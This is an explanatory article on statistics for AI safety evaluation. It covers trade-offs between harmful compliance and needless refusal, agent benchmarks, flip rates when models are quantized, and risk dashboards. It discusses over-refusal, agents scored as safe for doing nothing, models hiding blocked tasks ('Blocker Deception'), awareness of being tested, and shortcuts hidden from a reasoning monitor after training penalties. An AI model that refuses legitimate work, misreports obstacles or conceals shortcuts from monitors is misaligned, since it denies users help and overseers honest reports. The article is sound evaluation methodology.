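Model A produces 4,000 fewer harmful compliances than model B but 396,000 more needless refusals, or 99 for each harmful compliance prevented. Giving the models the same score therefore treats one harmful compliance as exactly as bad as 99 needless refusals. A is the best of the three models if a harmful compliance is worse than that, and B is the best if it is less bad. At exactly 99, all three are equally good, and C is never better than both of the others.

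The equal-weight average always contains such a rate of exchange. If a share *p* of requests is harmful, the rate is (1 − *p*)/*p*. It is 1 when half the requests are harmful and 999 when 0.1% are, so the same average implies different trade-offs in different products.

A developer can also work in the other direction and choose the threshold from the costs. If one harmful compliance is as bad as *k* needless refusals, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

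*c* = ln((1 − *p*)/(*pk*)) / *d′*

When 1% of requests are harmful, A's threshold is right if *k* is about 380, and B's is right if *k* is about 26. A medical chatbot and a tool for writing birthday cards could reasonably be at opposite ends of that range.

These counts assume that the test requests resemble real ones. Tests of over-refusal often use harmless requests that look harmful, which models refuse far more often than requests for recipes. Suppose only 5% of benign traffic resembles the test and the models answer the rest. A's needless refusals then fall from 445,500 to 22,275, and the rate of exchange between A and B falls from 99 to about 5. Someone who considers one harmful compliance as bad as 20 needless refusals would then choose A instead of B.

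Developers can measure some of this directly. Interconnects' newsletter article *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figures for its model Claude Fable 5. Safeguards handed fewer than 5% of sessions over to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. This rate comes from real use, but it combines correct and needless handovers. If 5% of sessions were handed over and 1% were harmful, at least four fifths of the handovers would be needless. A needless handover harms the user less than a needless refusal, since Opus still answers, and this can justify a stricter threshold.

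### A published Safety Score

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, include both errors in their Safety Score, which is 1 minus the unweighted average of five failure rates. HarmBench, StrongReject and WildJailbreak measure how often a model gives harmful answers. XSTest and WildBenign ("WildB" in the paper's tables) measure how often it refuses benign requests. A lower rate is better on all five, so the score has no orientation error.

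The score gives harm a weight of 3/5 and over-refusal 2/5 because three of its tests measure harm and two measure over-refusal. A model that refused everything would score 0.60. Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, scored 0.598 before any extra safety training, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B scored 0.558.

The training method uses two copies of one model. A frozen copy sees a safety instruction along with each harmful request, and the other copy learns to respond the same way without seeing the instruction. Fu and colleagues compared several instructions. One is a single-sentence request to refuse harmful prompts. A stricter one allows only refusal and rules out safer versions and academic discussion. The table shows the average results for Qwen3-0.6B in percent, with the WildJailbreak rates calculated from the published score.

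| | Short instruction | Strict instruction | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, harmful answers | 73.0 | 5.1 | +13.6 |
| StrongReject, harmful answers | 49.0 | 13.0 | +7.2 |
| WildJailbreak, harmful answers | 51 | 27 | +4.8 |
| XSTest, benign requests refused | 5.7 | 9.3 | −0.7 |
| WildBenign, benign requests refused | 0.3 | 23.5 | −4.6 |
| Safety Score | 64.2 | 84.4 | +20.2 |

Most of the gain comes from a large fall in harmful answers. But the model trained with the strict instruction also refuses 23.5% of the benign requests in WildBenign, up from almost none, and this lowers the score by less than five points. The size of that increase is uncertain, because the 23.5% is an average over training runs with different amounts of benign data and has a standard deviation of 18.4 points. Fu and colleagues also chose the checkpoint with the highest Safety Score in each run, which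 favors checkpoints that gain more points by reducing harmful answers than they lose through over-refusal.

In the published averages, both over-refusal rates were higher with the strict instruction than with the short one for all three models tested. These averages do not support a figure caption in the paper, which says that harm fell with "no corresponding increase in over-refusal".

Signal detection gives mixed evidence that the strict instruction made Qwen3-0.6B better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. *d′* rises from about 1.0 to 3.0 when HarmBench is paired with XSTest, but falls from about 2.7 to 1.3 when WildJailbreak is paired with WildBenign, which comes from the same collection. These figures are rough because they count every answer that was not harmful as a refusal. Still, they suggest that the model improved on plain harmful requests, while on the WildJailbreak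 collection it mostly became more likely to refuse.

Fu and colleagues recognize the weighting problem elsewhere in the paper. They compared versions of their training method that measure the distance between the two copies differently. One version scored 88.80 and another 88.18. The first had 3.6 points less harm but 3.8 points more over-refusal, so with equal weights for the two errors it scores 88.96 and the second scores 89.09. They kept the second version because needless refusals are the failure that users notice most.

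The main experiments used much more training data. The new method had a higher Safety Score than the earlier ThinkSafe method in all five models, and in four of them it also refused fewer WildBenign requests. In the fifth, Qwen3-1.7B, the score rose from 89.9 to 92.9, but refusals of those requests also rose, from 7.6% to 20.8%.

### Separate errors in system cards

AI companies publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model and what they found. Several cards from 2026 treat the two refusal errors separately.

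Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 compares the model with its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, on cybersecurity requests in a coding tool. Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably but also refused more legitimate ones. A lower threshold for refusing would produce this pattern, although sensitivity may have changed too.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports results for single harmful requests and single benign requests in separate sections. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable responses to harmful ones somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Fable 5.1 is the same model with stricter safeguards for the general public. Anthropic deliberately set its cybersecurity classifiers (separate models that block risky exchanges) to stop some benign uses while it works on making them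 more accurate. In signal detection terms, it chose a strict criterion until it could improve sensitivity.

The tests of benign requests used Mythos 5.1, so the low over-refusal rate they found does not measure how often Fable's classifiers block legitimate work. A buyer needs error rates for the whole product, including any filters around the model.

Sometimes both error rates fall or stay low. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 has a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. A fall in both error rates is good evidence of better sensitivity, because moving a threshold cannot reduce both.

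Separate rates still need margins of error. In the 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic reports a harmless response rate of 98.76% on harmful requests, up from 97.27% for Opus 4. Refusals of benign requests rose from 0.05% (±0.07) to 0.08% (±0.09), a difference well within the margins. *d′* is not much use when rates are this close to zero, because moving the benign refusal rate from 0.01% to 0.17%, both within the published margin, would change Opus 4.1's *d′* from 6.0 to 5.2.

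### Tests that reward agents for doing nothing

An agent is a model that acts, for example by running code or filling in web forms. Over-refusal in an agent means leaving a legitimate task undone, but most safety tests for agents would not notice. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, classified 40 benchmarks of agent behavior by how they treat safety and usefulness:

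| What the benchmark reports | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Unsafe behavior only | 24 (60%) |
| Safety and task success separately | 12 |
| One joint score | 3 |
| Over-refusal | 1 |

On a benchmark that reports only unsafe behavior, an agent that refuses every task gets a perfect score. Some agents also look safe because they are incompetent. Li and colleagues cite WASP, which tests whether web agents follow malicious instructions hidden in web pages. Its creators call the agents' resistance largely "security by incompetence", because attacks often failed because the agent could not carry them out. A more capable agent could do worse on such a test without being more willing to cause harm.

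Li and colleagues also ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks and found no evidence that the rankings agreed. Agreement was 0.10, where 0 means none and 1 means identical rankings. The four benchmarks cover different risks, so their rankings need not agree, but the result is a good reason not to treat a score on one as a measure of agent safety in general.

### Completion under policy

ST-WebAgentBench is one of the three benchmarks with a joint score. Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, built 375 tasks in business software and attached 3,057 rules to them, such as asking the user before deleting a record. Their score, completion under policy (CuP), is the share of tasks that an agent completes without breaking any rule:

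CuP = (tasks completed with no violations) / (all tasks)

Three agents completed 24.3% of tasks on average, but their average CuP was 15.0%. About 38% of completed tasks therefore involved at least one violation.

| Agent | Tasks completed | CuP | Completed tasks with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentWorkflowMemory | 34% | 20% | 59% |
| WorkArena-Legacy | 26% | 15% | 58% |
| WebVoyager | 12.8% | 10.3% | 80% |

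WebVoyager has the best record in the last column, but Levy and colleagues also attribute this to incompetence, since it seldom got far enough into a task for the rules to apply. It ranks last on CuP because it completed so little.

CuP also depends on how many rules each task has. Average CuP fell from 18.2% on tasks with one rule to 7.1% on tasks with five or more, while the completion rate barely changed. CuP scores are therefore not comparable between benchmarks with different numbers of rules per task.

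### Why separate rates are not enough for agents

Suppose an agent completes 60% of its runs and behaves safely in 60%. With those rates, anywhere from 20% to 60% of its runs could be both complete and safe. The figure is 20% if all the unsafe runs are among the completed ones, and 60% if the unsafe runs are exactly the ones it fails to complete. The table shows these two extremes, along with an agent whose safety is unrelated to its success.

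| Out of 100 runs | Agent X | Agent Y | Agent Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 20 | 36 | 60 |
| Completed unsafely | 40 | 24 | 0 |
| Not completed, safe | 40 | 24 | 0 |
| Not completed, unsafe | 0 | 16 | 40 |

If a share *s* of runs are complete and a share *t* are safe, the share that are both lies between *s* + *t* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of *s* and *t*. This range is narrow when both rates are high. If both are 95%, between 90% and 95% of runs are complete and safe, so reporting the two rates separately is nearly sufficient for a very good agent.

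For chatbots the problem usually doesn't arise, because a single request is either harmful or benign, so a model can make only one of the two errors on it. It does arise when each harmful request has a benign counterpart, as in Scale AI's FORTRESS. Models A and B would each handle both requests correctly in 50% to 55% of pairs, and C would in 50% to 75%. C could therefore be the best of the three at telling matched requests apart, or tied for the worst. Only a count of the pairs each model gets entirely right would show which.

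### The case for a joint score

Levy and colleagues argue that CuP penalizes excessive caution as well as recklessness. An agent that does nothing scores 0 on CuP, but the average of its completion and safety rates would be 50%. An agent that completes every task but always breaks a rule gets the same two scores. CuP therefore does not allow compensation between tasks. It also matches what a customer wants, a finished job with no rules broken, and gives developers a single target that they cannot reach by making the agent more timid.

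But CuP gives the same zero to an agent that stops to report a problem, one that gives up harmlessly and one that deletes the wrong records. Two agents could each have a CuP of 20%, even if one stops safely in the remaining 80% of runs and the other breaks a rule in all of them. CuP works well for ranking agents by useful work, but deciding whether to release one also requires a limit on unsafe runs.

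The four counts in the table above give both CuP, which is the top row, and the number of runs with a violation, which is the sum of the two "unsafe" rows. Levy and colleagues likewise publish completion rates and violations of each type of rule alongside CuP.

An evaluator should also decide how to count repeated attempts. Levy and colleagues credit an agent if any of three attempts succeeds. This is a fair test of capability but a lenient test of safety, because every attempt affects a customer. AgentWorkflowMemory has a CuP of 20% under this rule, but only 5% when it must complete the task and follow the rules in all three attempts.

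## Comparing two versions item by item

A team has to measure a model's refusal rates again whenever the model changes, for example through more training or through quantization, which stores the model's numbers in fewer bits to save memory. A refusal rate stays the same whenever the number of prompts the model newly refuses equals the number it no longer refuses, so a team that compares only the rates may wrongly conclude that the model behaves as it did before.

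Suppose a team sends the same 1,000 harmful prompts to an old and a new version, and each version refuses 900.

| | New version refuses | New version complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version refuses | 840 | 60 | 900 |
| Old version complies | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

A prompt whose outcome changes between the versions is a flip. Three figures summarize the table:

- Net change in refusals: 900 − 900 = 0
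- Total flips: (60 + 60) / 1,000 = 12%
- Loss among earlier refusals: 60 / 900 = 6.7%

The last figure is a conditional flip rate, because it counts only prompts that the old version refused. It matters most to anyone who approved the old version because of its refusals. The new version carries out 60 of the requests that the old one refused, and refusing 60 other requests does not make it safe to carry out these.

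A Wilson interval shows how precise this rate is. If *p* is the share of refusals lost, *n* is the number of earlier refusals and *z* is 1.96, the 95% interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 60 out of 900, the interval runs from 5.2% to 8.5%. The formula also works when no items flip. For a loss of 0 out of 900, it gives an interval from 0 to 0.4%, while the simplest textbook formula gives one of zero width.

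Different models can also have similar scores but behave differently on many items. Among the models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested, 41 pairs were so close in ability that a 40-item test could not separate them on any of the eight benchmarks. The models in each pair still had different outcomes on a median of 1,052 of about 5,000 items.

### What McNemar's test leaves out

McNemar's test is the standard way to compare two sets of paired yes/no results. It ignores the prompts on which the versions agree. If *b* refusals became compliances and *c* compliances became refusals, the test statistic is

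(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

With 60 flips each way, the statistic is 0 and the test detects no difference. The statistic is also 0 with 5 flips each way, so it doesn't show whether there were 10 flips or 120. With 120 flips, the split must be at least 71 to 49 for the statistic to be significant at the usual 5% level.

The test checks only whether the overall rate changed, but it does that well. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, sent 400 jailbreak prompts to Llama-3.2-3B and to a copy with its weights stored in 4 bits. The original complied with 45.0% and the copy with 34.8%. Treating these as two unrelated samples would give a p-value of about 0.003. Pairing the results by prompt shows that the copy stopped complying with 54 prompts and started complying with only 13, which gives a p-value below one in a million.

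### From accuracy to refusals

Research on flips began with ordinary test answers. In *Accuracy Is Not All You Need* (2024), which Kaya cites, Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues found that quantized models changed individual answers while their accuracy stayed about the same. In 2026, researchers looked for hidden changes in refusals.

In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) used the conditional flip rate to study compression that leaves a model's weights unchanged. While a model writes, it keeps a cache of numbers called keys and values for every token (word or word fragment) so far. The cache grows with the length of the text, so operators often store it in fewer bits. Xu and colleagues measured how many of a model's refusals became compliances when they compressed the cache.

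Operators usually check such compression with perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B's perplexity rose by only 3%, but the model lost 15.2% of its refusals on AdvBench. With a 3-bit cache, LLaMA-3.1's perplexity rose sharply, to 31, but the model lost only 1.7% of its refusals. An operator who relied on perplexity would have approved Mistral-7B, which lost far more of its refusals.

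No single bit width was safe for all eleven models. Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90.3% of its refusals at 4 bits. Gemma-2-9B lost only 0.8% at 3 bits but 91.8% at 2 bits, so the result at one bit width is a poor guide to the result at the next.

The conditional flip rate measures changes in only one direction, but a damaged model can get worse in both. With a 2-bit cache, Yi-9B refused 85.2% of safe XSTest prompts, up from 2.0%, and complied with 54.9% of the unsafe prompts it had previously refused.

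Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, asked whether a team can skip safety tests when a compressed model's answers are still good. The study covers six models in various storage formats, for a total of 51 combinations, 45 of which are compressed versions that could be compared with a baseline. The compressed versions include AWQ and GPTQ, which use sample text to choose the rounded weights, and several GGUF formats, such as Q2_K and Q3_K_S.

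A version counted as a hidden danger if its quality fell by no more than 2 percentage points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10 points. A near-hidden danger could lose up to 5 points of quality. Nine versions were hidden dangers and one was a near-hidden danger. Quality in the table is BERTScore, which compares the meaning of an answer with that of a reference answer.

| Model | Format | Change in quality | Change in refusal rate |
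|---|---|---|---|
| llama3.2-1b | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| llama3.2-1b | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| llama3.2-3b | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| llama3.2-3b | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| mistral-7b | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| llama3.2-1b | Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| mistral-7b | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| qwen2.5-7b | Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |
| mistral-7b | Q2_K (near-hidden) | −2.12 | −11.36 |

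Seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ versions are on the list. The two that lost the most refusals also gained the most in quality, so a team that tested quality first would probably have approved them.

The smaller losses are less certain. All the refusal figures are multiples of 1/220, which suggests that the test had 220 prompts and that the smallest loss is about 25 refusals. The Q3_K_S case also depends on how refusals are counted. By the AI judge's labels, no Q3_K_S version changed its refusal rate by more than 8.18 points, which is below the 10-point limit. The largest losses appear under either count, since the judge's labels also show changes of more than 50 points for AWQ and GPTQ. When a second AI judge relabeled 11,470 answers, all ten classifications stayed the same.

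Kadadekar reports changes in rates, which give only a minimum for the number of flips. A version with 25 fewer refusals has turned at least 25 refusals into compliances, and perhaps many more. The new version in the 1,000-prompt example would pass the same rule, because its refusal rate did not fall.

The overall rate can stay stable while results on individual prompts change. None of Kadadekar's six versions in Q4_K_M, a 4-bit GGUF format, changed its judged refusal rate by more than 2.73 points. Kaya tested two models in the same format and also found no significant net shift, but the judge's labels changed on 15.8% of prompts for one model and 11.5% for the other.

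### Are the flips only noise?

The main objection to counting flips is that many would happen even if the model had not changed. Chat products usually choose words partly at random, so a model may refuse a borderline prompt once and answer it the next time.

This could explain every flip in the 1,000-prompt example. Suppose one model always refuses 750 of the prompts and refuses each of the other 250 with 60% probability. If a team runs this model twice, the expected counts match the table above, with 840 prompts refused both times, 60 flips in each direction and 40 prompts answered both times.

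Judge errors also create flips. If a judge mislabels a share *e* of replies at random, the comparison will show flips on 2*e*(1 − *e*) of the prompts even when both versions behave identically. An error rate of 6.4% produces flips on 12% of prompts.

Kaya checked some of the judge's flips by hand, without knowing which version had written which reply. For Qwen2.5-3B, the judge had labeled 101 pairs of replies differently, and Kaya found a difference in harmfulness in only 43 of them. In those 43, the harmful reply came from the 4-bit copy 34 times and from the original 9 times. Many of the judge's flips were mistakes, but the imbalance between the two directions was larger in Kaya's labels than in the judge's.

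An evaluator can answer the objection by measuring how often flips occur when nothing has changed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues sent the same items to hosted models more than once. The results changed on a median of 2.8% of items on Do-Not-Answer and 25% on TruthfulQA. A flip rate of 12% would be about four times the usual level on Do-Not-Answer but about half the usual level on TruthfulQA. Part of the gap comes from scoring, because the TruthfulQA judge measures similarity to reference answers and applies a cutoff, so a small change in wording can change the result.

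The baseline should come from the same model as well as the same benchmark. One hosted model's TruthfulQA results differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6% of items, while repeat runs differed on only 2.0%. The behavior of the model served under that name had almost certainly changed, even though 33.6% looks unremarkable next to the median of 25%.

### Choosing the right baseline

Kaya's study shows that the choice of baseline can determine the conclusion. In one experiment, the models received 562 harmful requests, each with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply already written. This makes refusal harder and leaves many replies close to the boundary between refusing and complying. The table compares each original model with its compressed copies and, for two of the models, with itself.

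| | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and 8-bit copy: labels changed | 9.6% | 10.1% | 3.0% |
| Original and 8-bit copy: net change in harmful replies | +0.7 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Original and 4-bit copy: labels changed | 18.0% | 18.5% | 8.0% |
| Original and 4-bit copy: net change in harmful replies | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Two random runs of the original: labels changed | 15.1% | 18.9% | not tested |
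| Random runs of the original and 4-bit copy: labels changed | 18.1% | 19.4% | not tested |

The pattern in the 1,000-prompt example also occurred with a real model, Llama-3.2-3B. In its 4-bit copy, 104 labels changed, 52 in each direction, so the net change was zero.

In the rows without random runs, the models always chose the most likely next token, so repeating a run with the same weights gave identical text every time. A team that used those repeats as its baseline would count zero flips there and attribute every flip in the compressed model to compression. Kaya therefore used an 8-bit copy as the baseline, since 8-bit storage barely affects how well a model predicts text. The 8-bit copy still changed up to a tenth of the labels.

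Llama's 4-bit copy had almost twice as many flips as the 8-bit copy, but only slightly more than random runs of the original (19.4% against 18.9%). The random baseline makes more sense for a product that chooses words at random, because its users already experience that much variation. If a product always picks the most likely token, the 8-bit copy is the better comparison.

The conditional flip rate would not have shown that only Qwen2.5-3B had a net shift towards harmful replies. The published counts imply that 14.8% of Qwen's harmless replies became harmful (68 of 461), compared with 13.3% of Llama's (52 of 390). In the other direction, 33 of Qwen's harmful replies became harmless and 52 of Llama's did, so Llama's flips cancelled out. Anyone who reports a conditional flip rate should therefore also report the flips in the other direction.

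Combining the three models would also have hidden the shift in Qwen2.5-3B, which is significant by itself. Across all three, 138 replies became harmful and 112 became harmless, which is not a significant difference.

Kaya concludes that a changed label on a given prompt is not evidence of an effect, and reports flips only as context for the net change. That rule is sensible for a study of compression's average effect, but too strict for a team about to ship one version with fixed settings, because a dangerous prompt that now works will keep working for everyone who sends it.

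### Tracing a shift to its cause

Once a net shift exceeds the baseline, a team may want to know whether its specific change caused the shift or whether any disturbance of that size would have done the same. Kaya tested this with 4-bit rounding, which adds a small error to each weight it rounds. Kaya reversed the sign of every error, replaced the errors with random ones of the same overall size, and scaled the real errors to half and double their size.

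The table shows the resulting percentage-point change in harmful or compliant replies. Qwen2.5-3B received requests with a compliant reply already started, while Llama-3.2-3B received jailbreak prompts and wrote the whole reply.

| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding error | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Same error with its sign reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
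| Six random errors, average | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Six random errors, range | −2.5 to +2.7 | −7.3 to +6.5 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The shift grows with the real error, changes direction when the error is reversed, and is close to zero when averaged over the random errors. This is good evidence that each shift came from the particular way the weights were rounded. The evidence is weaker for Llama, because three of the six random errors were made by shuffling the real ones, and those three moved the model by an average of −4.8 points, about half the real shift.

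The range for Llama suggests that a single random disturbance could move compliance by about 7 points in either direction. A significant McNemar result therefore shows that two versions differ on the test, but not that a new training method caused the difference. To credit the method, a developer would need to repeat the training with different random starting conditions.

Studies of the same model can disagree because every compressed copy has its own rounding error. Kadadekar's GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-3B refused harmful requests 20.9 points less often than the original, while Kaya's GPTQ version complied with jailbreak prompts 5.2 points less often. The two studies also used different prompts, so neither result predicts how another GPTQ copy would behave.

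### Comparing whole tests

The same method can compare results test by test instead of prompt by prompt. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer and users intend. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. An average over all the tests could easily have stayed level despite these changes.

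OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers these omissions under a separate heading, "Blocker Deception". OpenAI also reports that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce them. Reporting the result separately is useful because developers can fix an omission only after finding out that it happens.

When a suite contains many tests, a few scores will change by chance. With a 5% threshold, 20 independent tests will produce one false alarm on average. Lower scores on two tests of the same behavior are stronger evidence than lower scores on two unrelated tests, but if the two tests share prompts or a judge, they provide less than twice as much evidence as one.

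Omission rates should also be calculated over only the tasks where the model was blocked, because a model can't fail to report an obstacle it never met. Suppose an old version is blocked in 200 of 1,000 tasks and hides this in 20, while a more capable version is blocked in 100 and hides it in 18. Omissions have fallen from 2.0% to 1.8% of all tasks, but have risen from 10% to 18% of the tasks where the model was blocked.

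Equal scores are harder to interpret when the newer model is better at recognizing tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, points out that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time and infers from the similar scores that alignment is losing ground. The scores alone cannot establish that, but the difference in test awareness makes them weaker evidence that behavior in real use is unchanged.

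A measure can also improve because the behavior has become harder to see. For example, a developer might penalize a model during training whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. The number of shortcuts the model mentions might then fall by 60%, while the share of its shortcuts that it doesn't mention rises from 10% to 40%.

How serious the change is depends on whether the last two percentages are shares of all shortcuts taken or of all attempts. Suppose they are shares of shortcuts, and the model faces the same tasks each time. For every 1,000 shortcuts before the penalty, the model discussed 900 and hid 100. Afterward it discusses 360 and hides 240, so total shortcuts have fallen by 40% but hidden ones have more than doubled. If the percentages are shares of attempts, hidden shortcuts have quadrupled, and the total has also risen unless the model openly took shortcuts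 in at least half of its attempts before the penalty. In either case, a monitor that searched the reasoning for shortcuts would report a large improvement even though hidden shortcuts, which it could not detect, had increased.

### A procedure for comparing versions

An item-by-item comparison pairs the two versions' results on each prompt. Both versions should receive the same prompts, with the same system prompt, settings and judge. The comparison should also count any prompt that lacks a valid result from one or both versions, because dropping it without reporting it could remove a flip.

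The report should then show the two-by-two table in whole numbers, followed by the net change, the total number of flips, and the share of earlier refusals that were lost, with its Wilson interval. A second table should cover benign prompts. Llama's 4-bit copy complied with fewer jailbreaks, but its refusal rate was also 5.7 points higher on harmless prompts that Kaya had chosen for their jailbreak style, so it had not simply become safer.

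Next, list the flips by severity, using categories chosen before the test. The 120 flips in the example might divide like this:

| Severity of the request | Refusals lost | Refusals gained |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 14 | 2 |
| Moderate | 26 | 22 |
| Mild | 20 | 36 |
| Total | 60 | 60 |

McNemar's test shows no significant difference in the totals. Among the severe requests, the split of 14 to 2 has a p-value of 0.004, which remains significant after correcting for testing three categories. The new version is stricter about mild requests and more willing to carry out severe ones. Someone should read all 14 replies, since the judge may have misclassified some of them.

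The final step is to compare the flips with repeat runs of the old version. A repeat run also lets McNemar's test detect lost refusals even when gains on other prompts offset them. Suppose the old version refused 900 prompts the first time. When asked again, it complies with 25 of them, while the new version complies with 60. If 15 prompts are in both groups, the new version alone lost 45 refusals and the repeat run alone lost 10. Two runs of an unchanged model would be equally likely to lose any given refusal, so a split of 45 to 10 is strong evidence of a real loss. If the old version always gives the same reply, a nearly identical copy, such as an 8-bit one, can replace the repeat run.

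For severe flips, it is worth running each prompt ten times on both versions. If the old version refuses every time and the new version refuses once, the model's behavior has really changed. If both versions refuse about six times in ten, the problem already existed in the old version.

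## Reading and building risk dashboards

A risk dashboard ranks AI models, or the companies that build them, and usually gives each one a headline number. Journalists, investors and officials read these rankings, but few of them see the item-by-item results that let a developer compare two versions of a model. They depend on whatever else the publisher reports with the headline number. Five dashboards from 2025 and 2026 differ greatly in how much they report.

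### A C+ built from six grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies rather than models. The Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year. The summer edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators, which range from tests for dangerous capabilities to whistleblowing policies.

Seven outside experts read the evidence and give letter grades in six domains, although not every expert grades every domain. Each letter has a value on the US grade-point scale, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. The Institute averages the experts' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores with equal weight. Anthropic came first with a C+ and a score of 2.66. The table shows that score recomputed from the published letters.

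| Domain | Grade | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | C+ | 2.3 |
| Current Harms | B− | 2.7 |
| Safety Frameworks | B− | 2.7 |
| Existential Safety | D+ | 1.3 |
| Governance and Accountability | B | 3.0 |
| Information Sharing | B+ | 3.3 |
| Average | | 2.55 |

The result is 0.11 below the published score, probably because the Institute averages exact scores and rounds each one down to a letter for printing. Under that rule, a B− covers 2.70 to 2.99, and six letters like Anthropic's could average anywhere from 2.55 to 2.90. The rule fits the totals of all nine companies. It also explains why 2.66 is a C+ even though it is closer to a B−. But the Institute doesn't always follow it, because OpenAI's 2.28 is a C in the scorecard and a C+ in the text.

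Rounding matters more further down the ranking. Z.ai is fifth with 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud sixth with 0.87, but their letter grades average 0.57 and 0.68, so ranking them by letter grade would reverse their order. F is the least precise grade because it covers every score from 0 to 0.69.

Anthropic's total also reveals little about its grade on existential safety, the domain that covers plans for controlling AI systems at least as capable as humans. The Institute reports that no company exceeds a C− there, but its scorecard shows no grade above a D+. Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F. One reviewer judged Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". The domain makes up only a sixth of the total, so if Anthropic's score there fell to zero, its overall score would drop to about 2.4, which would still be a C+ and the highest of any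 company.

A total score can also stay level or rise between editions while part of what it measures gets worse. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave Anthropic 2.64. A year later, Anthropic's score was almost the same, although the company had replaced a promise to pause development unilaterally with one that depends on its competitors. OpenAI's total rose from 2.10 to 2.28 while its grade for current harms fell from a B to a C. The Institute had added two indicators to that domain, on safety incidents and military use, so part of the fall may reflect a broader test rather than worse conduct.

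Readers can't easily find out why a domain grade changed. The Current Harms domain combines benchmark results with lawsuits, incidents and military contracts. The Future of Life Institute lets each reviewer decide how much each of these should count, and acknowledges that this makes the grades less consistent. A good benchmark record can therefore make up for documented harm in one reviewer's grade but not in another's. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so a C could mean that every reviewer gave a C or that half gave a B and half a D. It does publish the evidence that the reviewers saw, so a skeptical reader could regrade the companies.

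Over-refusal has little influence on a company's overall score. Less than a fifth of HELM Safety tests over-refusal, and HELM Safety is one of nine indicators in Current Harms. If the nine indicators had equal weight, over-refusal on that benchmark would account for less than 0.4% of the overall score.

### Six unlike tests in one average

The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, runs its own tests on models. Its Risk Index is the average of six of them on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. At the launch in late 2025, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the tests measured:

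- how useful a model's answers are to biology questions that could serve either research or weapons
- how vulnerable it is to jailbreaks
- how overconfident it is on difficult exam questions
- how easily pressure makes it lie
- how much it schemes and deceives in text-based scenarios
- how likely it is to take harmful actions in text adventure games

Running the same tests on every model makes the comparison fairer than one based on each company's own reports. But each test counts for a sixth of the index, whatever it measures. If a new version of a model scores 30 points worse on lying under pressure and 30 points better on exam overconfidence, its Risk Index doesn't change, even though few people who worry about dishonest AI would accept that trade.

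The exam test also depends on how much a model knows, because it compares stated confidence with actual accuracy. Suppose a model claims to be 90% sure of every answer and gets 10% right, a gap of 80 points. A later version claims the same confidence but gets 60% right, so the gap shrinks to 30 points. The Risk Index falls by 8.3 only because the new version knows more. On the biology test, greater knowledge raises the index unless the model refuses to answer. General progress can therefore improve one component, worsen another, and leave the average unchanged.

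As the Center for AI Safety describes them, none of the six tests counts over-refusal. A model that refused every request would give no useful biology answers, tell no lies and take no harmful actions. If the tests treated those refusals as harmless, it would score 0 on five of them. Even with the worst possible score of 100 on the exam test, its Risk Index would be 16.7, lower than the 33.6 scored by Claude Opus 4.5, the safest model on the index at launch. Model A would probably look safer than model B for the same reason, and its 45% over-refusal rate would not count against it.

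The Center publishes a separate capability ranking, and a model that refused everything would come last on it. But the text part of that ranking covers coding, systems administration, reasoning and games, so it would probably not show that a model like A, which does ordinary work well, refuses harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

The Center's benchmarks were still in use in mid-2026, when the Future of Life Institute included them among its indicators of current harms. One result can therefore be averaged several times before it reaches a headline.

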